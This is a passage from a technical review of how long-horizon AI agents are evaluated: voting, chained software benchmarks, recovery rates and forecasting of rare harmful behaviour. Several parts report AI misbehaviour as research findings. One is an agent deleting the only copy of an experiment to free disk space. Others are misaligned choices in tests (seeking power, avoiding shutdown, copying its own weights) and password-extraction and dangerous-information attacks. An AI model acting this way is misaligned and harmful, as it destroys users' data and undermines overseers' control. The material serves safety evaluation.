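All of this assumes that votes fail independently, because voting removes an error only if the other copies don't make the same one. On a step where the wrong answer has a 60% chance and the right one 40%, voting with k = 4 lowers the right answer's chance to 16%. Ten such steps among the million would almost certainly make the run fail. They would have no visible effect on the average error rate, and a random sample of 10,000 steps would miss all ten about 90% of the time.

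Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three, the full puzzle could still contain up to about 300 such steps.

In the full run, some errors were shared between votes on the same step. If every step had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues included very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong. MAKER therefore discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format and requests new ones, which removed some of the shared errors. One move, step 10,241, still needed 18 votes, for no apparent reason.

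Even on simple steps, voting sometimes helps only a little. When Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3-12B vote on each step of the running sum, it did only slightly better than without voting. This is possibly because all the votes were based on the same long history and so tended to be wrong together, whereas MAKER gives each copy of the model only the information needed for the current move.

### Tasks without checkable steps

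The Tower of Hanoi is unusually well suited to this method. A short description contains everything that matters about the current position, and only one move is correct. The testers know that move in advance, so they can measure the error rate. Votes are easy to count because all correct answers are identical.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish such execution from insight, which includes making plans and coming up with ideas. They expect insight to be harder to handle because it is more open-ended and some of its uncertainty may be impossible to remove. They made a first attempt to go beyond execution using multiplication, though it still has one correct answer that anyone can check. They had the model break each problem into smaller parts and vote on how to split it. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit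 numbers.

Much of an agent's ordinary work has no such answer. If a server becomes slow, several repairs may be reasonable, and two good ones will rarely match word for word. Another model could judge whether they are equivalent, but its errors would also affect the results. The best repair may also depend on changes made days earlier, just as a coding agent's work depends on its own earlier changes to a program, so a short description of the current state could leave out information the agent needs.

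Voting is also poor protection against misbehaviour caused by a shared misunderstanding. If the model wrongly treats deleting old customer records as permitted, most copies will probably vote to delete them. The copies would agree quickly, and a tester who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would wrongly conclude that the step was safe.

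## Software projects: separate stages compared with one continuous run

MAKER's designers could test each move on its own, but in a software project each change builds on earlier ones. Two groups of researchers have therefore compared how agents do on each stage when starting from correct code and when starting from their own earlier work.

### Fixing a series of bugs

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) collected 100 chains of bug reports, covering 304 bugs, from 54 Python projects. Each chain has three to five bugs in the order the project's developers fixed them, and the fixes change overlapping code. To avoid chains that would fail just because the bugs were too hard, they kept only those where a test model fixed more than half of the bugs separately.

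Seven models attempted the chains, each with three methods of managing its conversation history. In the separate condition, the testers reset the code before each bug and applied the developers' fixes for the earlier ones. In the continuous condition, the agent carried its own code forward from one bug to the next. A fix counted only if the code passed the bug's own tests and every test that should already have been passing.

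Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs on average in the separate condition and 36.5% in the continuous one. The rate fell for all 21 combinations of model and method. Averaging the published results over the models shows where the fall came from:

| | Separate, from correct code | Continuous, from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|
| First bug fixed | 55% | 56% |
| Second bug fixed | 63% | 35% |
| Third bug fixed | 65% | 22% |
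| Every bug in the chain fixed | 20% | 17% |

Later bugs weren't harder in themselves, since agents starting from correct code fixed slightly more of them. Letting agents keep their conversation from one bug to the next hardly changed the average (36.9%), so the problem seems to be the code rather than what the agent could remember.

When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to one shared file, the agent's earlier fix had usually changed too little. Incomplete fixes outnumbered excessive ones by about nine to one. In one chain, the agent's only change for the second bug was a script that reproduced the problem. Its repair of the third bug worked when starting from correct code, but in the chain it counted as a failure because several other tests failed.

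This example suggests that the benchmark may count some failures more than once. When an agent reaches the third bug, the tests that should already pass can include tests for the first two. If so, an agent that leaves one bug unfixed can fail the next one too, even if it fixes that one correctly.

The share of failures caused by earlier work is also uncertain. In the runs with the simplest method of managing history, 318 of the 663 failures on second and third bugs (48%) were on bugs that the same agent had fixed when starting from correct code. Jin and colleagues attribute all 318 to the agent's earlier changes. But an agent with a 50% chance of fixing every bug, whatever the state of the code, would also produce a figure of about 50%. Real agents are more consistent than that on most tasks, so chance probably explains only part of the 318. Chance can't explain the fall in the average from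 63% to 35% on the second bug.

The paper also contains an inconsistency. An appendix breaks down the results by the dataset each chain came from, and the rates for continuous work range from 37.2% to 68.2%. No average of those rates could be as low as 36.5%. Weighting them by the number of chains gives a fall of about 7 or 8 points instead of 22. Every breakdown shows an effect in the same direction, but its size is in doubt.

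### Building features on top of one another

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, tested larger pieces of work by dividing part of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones. Each milestone is a coherent development goal, such as a new feature, and changes 27 files on average. They also worked out which milestones depend on which. In continuous work, the agent receives each milestone after submitting the ones that milestone depends on, and all the agent's changes stay in the code. In separate tests, the agent starts each milestone from the project's real code at that point in its history.

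Leading models scored above 80% on separate milestones, but the best score in continuous work was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in continuous work.

These scores give partial credit, so they are not success rates. In continuous work, no agent fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones. The score combines recall, the share of a milestone's required tests that the agent made pass, with precision, which is roughly the share of changed test results that were improvements:

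score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At an average milestone, the agent must make 17 tests pass and keep more than 6,000 others passing. Suppose it makes all 17 pass, but an old mistake still causes 100 of the others to fail. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 18/118, or 15% (the formula adds one to both counts), so its score is 26%. One unrepaired mistake can therefore lower the agent's score on many later milestones.

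The results fit this pattern. As projects went on, agents kept implementing new features at a nearly steady rate, but precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still write new code but failed to stop old faults from accumulating. A company still ends up with a broken program, but it matters for extrapolating from separate tests that the agent may have made one lasting mistake rather than dozens of new ones.

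### Predicting the whole project from its stages

A project can also fail simply because it has many stages. Projects in SWE-Milestone have 14 milestones on average. Even if an agent had an 80% chance of fully completing each one, and its earlier work did no harm, it would complete all 14 only about 4% of the time.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, a position paper, propose a way to take this into account. Testers divide the project into stages that they can check, and prepare a checkpoint (a saved state of the code and conversation) for the start of each. They run the agent from each checkpoint to measure qᵢ, its chance of passing stage i when the earlier stages are complete. The predicted chance of completing the whole project is

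P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The testers then let the same agent do the whole project in end-to-end runs, where it lives with the results of its own earlier steps. If it succeeds with probability P_observed, they report the log ratio

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

which Peng and colleagues call the horizon residual. It is zero if the stages predict the whole correctly and positive if the agent does worse than predicted. They distinguish three reasons why agents fail more often on longer projects:

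| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| More stages: each is no harder, but more of them must succeed | Measure success on each stage and multiply |
| Harder stages: long projects contain more difficult work | Compare short and long projects with equally difficult stages |
| Damage from earlier work: what the agent has done so far makes later stages harder | Compare runs that keep the earlier work with runs that reset or repair it |

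Multiplying the measured rates already accounts for the number of stages and their difficulty. A positive log ratio therefore suggests damage but doesn't prove it. The agent may also have lost track of its goal or had less time per stage than in the separate tests. A checkpoint can make a stage easier by showing the agent what to work on next.

To tell these apart, testers have to change one thing at a time. Peng and colleagues describe a benchmark of very long software tasks. The agent's software condensed its conversation history in 71 runs, and none of those runs succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Condensing the history might have caused the failures, or it might have happened more often in runs that were already going badly.

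### How many runs the comparison needs

In the paper's main example, an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. The predicted chance of making all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes 10% of end-to-end runs, the log ratio of predicted to actual success is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41, meaning it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted.

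With mᵢ trials of stage i and m₀ end-to-end runs, the variance of the estimated log ratio is approximately

Var(Γ) ≈ Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢ qᵢ) + (1 − P_observed)/(m₀ P_observed)

With 50 trials of each of the four repairs and 50 end-to-end runs, the repairs contribute 4 × 0.2/(50 × 0.8) = 0.02 to the variance, and the end-to-end runs contribute 0.9/(50 × 0.1) = 0.18. The standard error is the square root of the total, √0.20, or about 0.45.

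| End-to-end runs | Standard error of the log ratio | How many times less often the agent succeeds than predicted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 1.7 to 9.9 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 2.5 to 6.8 |

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the end-to-end runs, because only about five of the 50 succeed. Even unlimited trials of the separate repairs would reduce the standard error only to 0.42. Stage tests therefore don't remove the need for end-to-end runs. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $88 per project in SWE-Milestone, so 200 end-to-end runs of one project would cost more than $17,000.

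The formula assumes that all trials are independent, but the stage tests and the end-to-end runs often use the same few tasks. Peng and colleagues warn that this makes the formula understate the uncertainty. That is true of errors that the stage estimates share with one another, but errors that they share with the end-to-end runs partly cancel in the ratio. Peng and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks, with all their stage trials and end-to-end runs, to see how much the log ratio changes, which accounts for both kinds of shared error.

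Wrong test results can also create a gap. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a separate judge disagreed with 32.4% of verdicts from tests taken from the original projects, but only 1.4% from tests written by hand for the benchmark.

### What the log ratio shows for the chains of bugs

Peng and colleagues don't calculate a log ratio from real data, but the results of ChainSWE are enough for a rough one. When agents attempted each bug in a separate run starting from correct code, they fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains. This is the success rate to expect in continuous work if earlier work does no damage. In continuous work they completed 17.0% of chains, so the log ratio is ln(20/17), or only 0.16. For one agent attempting each of the 100 chains once in each condition, the standard error would be about 0.3. Averaging over 21 combinations reduces this error only partly, because they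 all worked on the same chains.

(Multiplying the average success rates for the first, second and third bugs would have predicted about 23%. The prediction has to be calculated for each chain and then averaged, because the bugs in a chain are not a random mix.)

Separate tests therefore predicted the completion of whole chains quite well, even though they badly overestimated the number of bugs fixed. This is possible because a chain succeeds only if every fix is correct, so the log ratio depends only on stages that follow successful ones. If rᵢ is the chance of passing stage i in a continuous run after passing all the earlier ones, then

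Γ = Σ ln(qᵢ / rᵢ)

Damage left by a failed stage doesn't appear in this sum, because the run has already failed.

Continuous work seems to reduce success mainly in chains with an earlier failure. In continuous work, agents fixed the third bug in 22% of chains, and 17% of chains were complete successes, so about 5% had a correct third fix after an earlier failure. At least 65% of chains had an earlier failure, so agents fixed the third bug in at most about 8% of those. When agents started from correct code, they fixed the third bug more than half the time, even if they had failed an earlier one.

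Separate tests were a reasonable guide for a company that needs every stage to succeed, but they were much too optimistic for one that can tolerate some failures and wants to know how much work will get done. The company whose agent looks after servers for 30 days probably needs every serious job to succeed but can tolerate some failures in minor ones.

These chains are also very short, so going from three bugs to 30 daily jobs would be another extrapolation. If the small loss in ChainSWE were real and recurred at every later stage, the agent would complete 30 jobs in a row only about a tenth as often as separate tests predicted. It also matters how much the jobs depend on one another. Renaming a hundred unrelated files can do little damage, whereas changing a database's format affects every program that uses it.

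### When multiplying is the wrong prediction

The product assumes a fixed sequence of stages, each of which the agent must pass before the next. In real projects, the agent can often go back. Suppose that in the example of four repairs, a final test shows which repairs failed, and the agent can retry each of those once, again with an 80% chance of success. Each repair then succeeds 96% of the time, and the agent completes all four 85% of the time, about twice the predicted 41%.

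Retries can also hide damage from earlier edits. If that damage lowered the 85% to 41%, the log ratio would be zero, and the separate tests would appear to have predicted the project correctly. A log ratio near zero shows only that the effects left out of the prediction roughly cancel.

In projects that branch, an agent may complete the first stage correctly but differently from the developers. A checkpoint built from the developers' code then tests the second stage in a situation this agent would never have reached. For projects with branches, retries or recovery, Peng and colleagues recommend estimating how the agent moves from one state to another and simulating complete runs. This requires checkpoints for failed and half-finished states as well as correct ones.

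They also advise testers to choose the stages and checkpoints before seeing the end-to-end results, and to repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices. If the log ratio is positive for some choices and negative for others, testers can't draw a firm conclusion. The log ratio is also not very useful when the predicted success rate is close to zero, as it could easily be for a project with 14 milestones.

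### Errors that lead into unfamiliar states

Researchers who train robots to imitate people met the same problem earlier. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) considered a program that learns from an expert's demonstrations and makes errors at an average rate ε per step in the situations the expert reaches. After an error, the program may reach a situation that no demonstration covered, where it could do arbitrarily badly.

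Suppose a run has T steps, each of which can cost at most 1. An error at step t can then cost at most T − t + 1, if everything from that step on goes wrong. If errors are equally likely at every step, the expected extra cost is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

If the errors are concentrated at the start, the average number of bad steps can reach T²ε, which is Ross and Bagnell's bound. If errors are equally likely at every step and the error rate per step is ε = 0.1%, the worst case is an average of about 5 bad steps in a run of 100 and about 20 in a run of 200. A program that always recovered after one bad step would average 0.1 and 0.2. Doubling the length of the run therefore doubles the number of bad steps if the program recovers at once, but can quadruple that number if the program never recovers.

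Tests from correct checkpoints measure the equivalent of ε, because they place the agent in situations that competent developers created. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the program on situations it reaches through its own actions. The total number of errors grows with the square of the run's length only in the worst case, and the chance of making at least one error is at most Tε, which grows in proportion to length.

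Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that learning from demonstrations need not have a cost that grows with the square of the horizon. They analysed learners trained to give high probability to the expert's actions over complete demonstrations. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected loss is at most about

R × ln(N) / n

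where n is the number of full-length demonstrations, N is the number of strategies the learner can choose from, and R is the largest possible difference in total reward between two runs. The run's length does not appear in the formula. If only final success counts, R is 1 however long the run is. If every step earns a reward, R grows in proportion to length, and so does the loss.

This requires that the learner can represent the expert's strategy, and that N does not grow with the length of the run, as it would if the learner needed a separate rule for every step. The result is compatible with the older bound because Ross and Bagnell start from a given error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues limit the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a full run. If that chance is 1%, at most 1% of runs are affected, whether they have 100 steps or 10,000.

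Neither result shows how a particular coding agent will behave, and developers don't train such agents by imitation alone. Foster and colleagues also assume full-length demonstrations, so their result doesn't support extrapolating from short tests to long runs.

### How often agents recover

Whether real agents behave more like the worst case or like the program that recovers depends on the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use (tasks in a command-line terminal) and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, defined as the first step that was wrong given what the agent knew and led it away from a solution.

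First mistakes often came well into a run. In a subset of the runs selected as a benchmark, the median first mistake in software engineering came at step 14, and runs with mistakes had a median length of 23 steps. In computer use, the figures were 7 and 24. A test that stopped after ten steps would have missed more than half of the first mistakes in software engineering, but fewer than half in computer use. Wang and colleagues found an earlier median, but only among failed runs.

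Of the runs with a first mistake, 30.5% still solved the task. The rate differed greatly between the two main kinds of work, and the published counts allow a comparison with runs that had no marked mistake:

| | Solved the task despite a mistake | Solved the task with no marked mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 72% | about 77% |
| Computer use | 19% | about 52% |

In software engineering, a marked mistake hardly reduced the chance of success. Either agents repaired most of these mistakes or many did not matter much. Rahman and colleagues think software agents recover more often because failing tests and error messages show them what to fix. That is plausible, but the computer-use tasks were also harder even when agents made no mistakes. Within each field, agents recovered about as often whether or not their reasoning acknowledged the mistake. In software engineering, the rate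 was 76% in both cases. The paper describes its findings on recovery as directional because some of the samples are small.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues think one error leads to the next. That would fit Sinha and colleagues' finding that visible errors lower a model's accuracy. But a mixture of easy and hard runs could produce the same pattern, and could also explain the falling hazard in METR's data.

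An agent can't recover from every mistake. In a safety audit of the same runs, a language model flagged 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data or overwriting files, and judged 75% of them irreversible. Between 3 and 14 runs, depending on which of two models judged them, solved their task but also took an irreversible, destructive action. In one, the agent needed disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. A stage test that checks only the final result would count that run as a success.

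## Anthropic's forecasts of rare behaviour from the worst evaluation queries

An agent that deletes the only copy of an experiment does serious damage, but a test of ordinary size may not contain a single such mistake. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured how close each test query came to producing the unwanted behaviour. From the queries that came closest, they forecast how close the worst query would come in a deployment up to several hundred times larger than the test.

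### From single answers to probabilities

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. A tester who samples one answer per query sees only a pass or a fail. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly pass, as would one that does so once in a billion, but their elicitation probabilities are different.

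The forecast takes four steps:

1. Draw m evaluation queries from the same source as the deployment queries, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score there back into a probability.

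With 1,000 evaluation queries, the highest score is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches. The line gives the score for one query in n as −(ln n + b)/a, where a is negative. This makes −ln p a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose that the top query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The factor is then 9.21/13.82, or two-thirds:

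| One query in | −ln p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Extending a straight line in ln p instead would multiply p by 100 for each tenfold increase in queries, giving 100% at 100,000 queries and an impossible 10,000% at a million. The double logarithm avoids this because every score corresponds to a probability below 1.

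The forecast depends heavily on the few queries with the highest probabilities. If the top query in 1,000 had a probability about three times higher or lower, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 6.4% or 0.3% respectively, and chance alone often causes differences of that size. Using ten scores instead of two helps a little, but the ten scores still cover only the range from one in 100 to one in 1,000.

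The method uses fewer queries but not necessarily less computation. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁴ within ±20% by repeated sampling takes about 960,000 answers to a single query. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing behaviours whose probability they could calculate directly. Later work, such as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), has reduced the computation that sampling requires.

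### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, says that under fairly general conditions the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, after suitable rescaling. The type depends on how quickly the tail thins out, which statisticians describe with a number called the tail index, ξ:

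| Type | Tail index | Shape of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | ξ > 0 | Heavy: very high values stay fairly common |
| Gumbel | ξ = 0 | Falls off exponentially |
| Weibull | ξ < 0 | Ends at a fixed maximum |

(The Weibull type here is a mirror image of the Weibull model for failure times.) In the simplest Gumbel case, the share of queries that score above a high value ψ is proportional to e^(−ψ/β) for some constant β, so the logarithm of that share is linear in ψ. Jones and colleagues assume this case and call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method.

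They justify the assumption by analogy with language model training, where a model's average −ln p on real text falls roughly as a power of the computing power used. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst one is also a kind of search for a low −ln p, so it could plausibly follow a power law too, though the analogy doesn't prove this.

Ten scores are far too few to check whether the tail is Gumbel. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of an estimated tail index as about (1 + ξ)/√k for k scores. With k = 10 and a true Gumbel tail (ξ = 0), the standard error is 0.32, so the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.6 to 0.6 and include all three tail types.

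A good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate tail index either. In a trial with 2,000 prompts, Zhou found that adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28, and the fitted curves passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou's larger experiment gives the Gumbel assumption some support, since toxicity scores for four models' replies had tail indices between −0.18 and 0 after a logarithmic transformation of the probabilities. This support is indirect because the scores were for individual replies and were not elicitation probabilities.

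### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once.

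If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i, the aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The product is the survival probability from the 30-day example, with a different chance of failure for each query, so aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. Extending the line in the invented example gives:

| Deployment queries | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
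|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 74% |

The behaviour frequency in this example is about one in 2.6 million, which is the fraction of queries that would have an elicitation probability above 10%. A company worried about a user who has found a reliable way to get harmful answers should look at worst-query risk or behaviour frequency. If a single harmful answer would be a disaster, aggregate risk matters more.

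### Tests on requests for dangerous information

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries meant to draw out information about making or handling it. They divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the risk forecast from the evaluation sets with the risk measured in the deployment sets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all of which are now old.

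They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, which they call the log-normal method. The table gives the average size of the error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
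| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal method did worst on behaviour frequency because a moderate error in the height of the tail causes an enormous error in the estimated number of queries that cross a threshold.

For worst-query risk, the Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous because they give developers false confidence.

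An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten unless the others were far off. Even if every forecast in the 72% was off by the full factor of ten, the remaining 28% would have to be off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer relying on a single forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to.

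Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a success rate of 86% instead of 72%. The 86% figure covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. With 100,000 queries per substance, only one such split was possible for each substance and model, so the figure is based on at most 76 forecasts.

Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error on worst-query risk by 0.68 powers of ten, but the log-normal method hardly improved.

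Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many attack queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose the better model 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Fixed sentences and keywords

Most of these tests measured the probability of specific words, not whether the model gave useful instructions. For worst-query and aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues chose one sentence of harmful information per substance and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. A single pass through the model is enough, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of one key word, given the part of the sentence before it. This corresponds to an attacker who can write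 the start of the model's answer.

A model can phrase the same information in many ways, so the probability of one sentence can be far below the probability of a harmful answer. The tests therefore show that the probabilities of particular strings follow a predictable pattern, but they don't establish whether the chance of real harm does too.

Jones and colleagues looked into this with a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each query, or 500 where harmful answers were very rare, and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts of worst-query risk were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for the assumption that the deployment would be no worse than the evaluation set.

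This is the most realistic of the misuse tests, but it covers an easier range, with deployments of at most 10,000 queries. Each query was answered only 100 times, so most elicitation probabilities below 1% were estimated as zero. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about forecasts that start from probabilities like 10⁻⁶.

### Power-seeking and other misaligned choices

Companies that build on a model give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "you are an assistant for medical staff", and some of these prompts might accidentally make it behave badly. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and used each one as a query. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 107 multiple-choice questions, each with two options, one of them misaligned. In 41 of the questions the misaligned option involved seeking power, in 33 avoiding shutdown, and in 33 copying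 the model's own weights or other important information elsewhere.

The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned option. The worst-query forecast was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no system prompt in the evaluation set had pushed that probability above 50%, the average errors were 14 and 18 points. The worst-query method's advantage was therefore much smaller in the cases where a developer would need a forecast. When Jones and colleagues averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

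The Gumbel-tail method remained much more accurate than the log-normal method at forecasting behaviour frequency, with an average error of about a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000. But the models were answering multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended situations.

### Why forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low

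Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify three main sources of error in the method, apart from any difference between the evaluation and deployment distributions.

One source of error is chance in the ranking of the top scores, which makes the forecast too high on average. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score in a sample is on average rarer than that. The fitted line is therefore too steep, and the error grows as the line is extended. If the tail in the invented example were exactly straight, a typical forecast from 1,000 queries would put the top query in 100,000 at about 6% instead of the true 1.7%. Developers can remove this bias by assigning slightly different ranks to the scores, but the random scatter remains.

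The tail may also be curved. The forecast is then too high if very high scores are rarer than a straight line implies, and too low if they are more common.

The most serious problem arises when the evaluation set misses a rare kind of query that is much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of this kind. An evaluation set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the evaluation set contains none, the line is fitted only to ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low. A better curve would not fix this, because the ordinary queries may carry no information about the dangerous ones.

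The paper's first version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, described over-prediction, the safer error, as typical. The later version adds a test on prompts marked as toxic that users had sent to ChatGPT. The score was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

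Jones and colleagues probably had fewer underestimates because the queries for each substance all came from the same model and the same instructions, so an evaluation set was unlikely to miss an important kind of query. Real traffic is more varied. The direction of the error also depends on the behaviour. Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts of other properties of replies to real prompts, such as length and general toxicity, were usually too high.

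### Training the model to match the forecast

Since a better forecasting formula can't reveal kinds of query that the test missed, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set and adjust the model to reduce

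Σ wⱼ × (forecast scoreⱼ − actual scoreⱼ)²

where j runs over the highest deployment scores and the weights wⱼ give each tenfold increase in deployment size equal importance.

A model could also satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous on ordinary queries, so that the dangerous ones no longer stood out. This happened in one experiment without a safeguard, where the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest chance of a harmful answer rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks the parts of each update that would raise a query's risk score.

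Schwarzer and Niekum tested it in two artificial settings, both designed so that the original forecast would usually be too low. In one, a password game, a small language model had to keep a secret when given prompts meant to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error became about eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, reduced the squared error by less than a factor of 6, although both kinds of training reduced the risk itself by about the same amount.

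In the other setting, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. Here the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent to perform well. It did better only when a statistical correction was added to both forecasts, reducing the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26.

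A gentler version, which changes the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error on the real toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum adopted it after trying their main method and ordinary safety training on these prompts, both of which ruined the models' replies.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score depends only on the first word of a reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies and the trained model in none, which is good evidence that the trained model had not learned to do this.

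The approach is still far from practical use on leading systems. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and training requires scoring a deployment-sized set of queries, which the forecast was meant to avoid. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the approach to be most useful when developers need many forecasts for similar sets of queries.

### From a thousand queries to a billion

Jones and colleagues never compared a forecast with a real deployment. Their largest deployment sets were small enough to use as evaluation sets, because the forecasts could not have been checked otherwise. They suggest that reaching billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six factors of ten, and the fitted scores cover only one. A slight bend in the tail, or a kind of query that occurs once in a million, could make the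 forecast wrong without affecting any of the tests.

The method also assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing evaluation queries from past usage, much as OpenAI has since done in its simulated deployments. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that those simulations can't resolve very rare events. Past usage also can't represent attackers who change their approach after seeing how a new model responds.

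### Extending the method to long runs

The Gumbel-tail method extrapolates to more queries, not to longer runs. For the agent that looks after servers, testers could treat each starting situation as a query and estimate the chance that the agent misbehaves in the next hour. From 1,000 situations they might forecast the highest such chance among 100,000, but that forecast would not cover how the agent behaves in hour 400 of a single run.

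To forecast the worst of many 30-day runs, testers would need the probability of misbehaviour over a whole run from each starting situation. They couldn't calculate this in one pass, as they can the probability of a fixed sentence, because an agent can misbehave through countless sequences of actions and each action depends on what its tools return. Running each of 1,000 situations 100 times for 30 days would take 72 million machine hours, about 1,700 times as many as the 59 clean runs of the zero-failure test, and most probabilities below 1% would still be estimated as zero.

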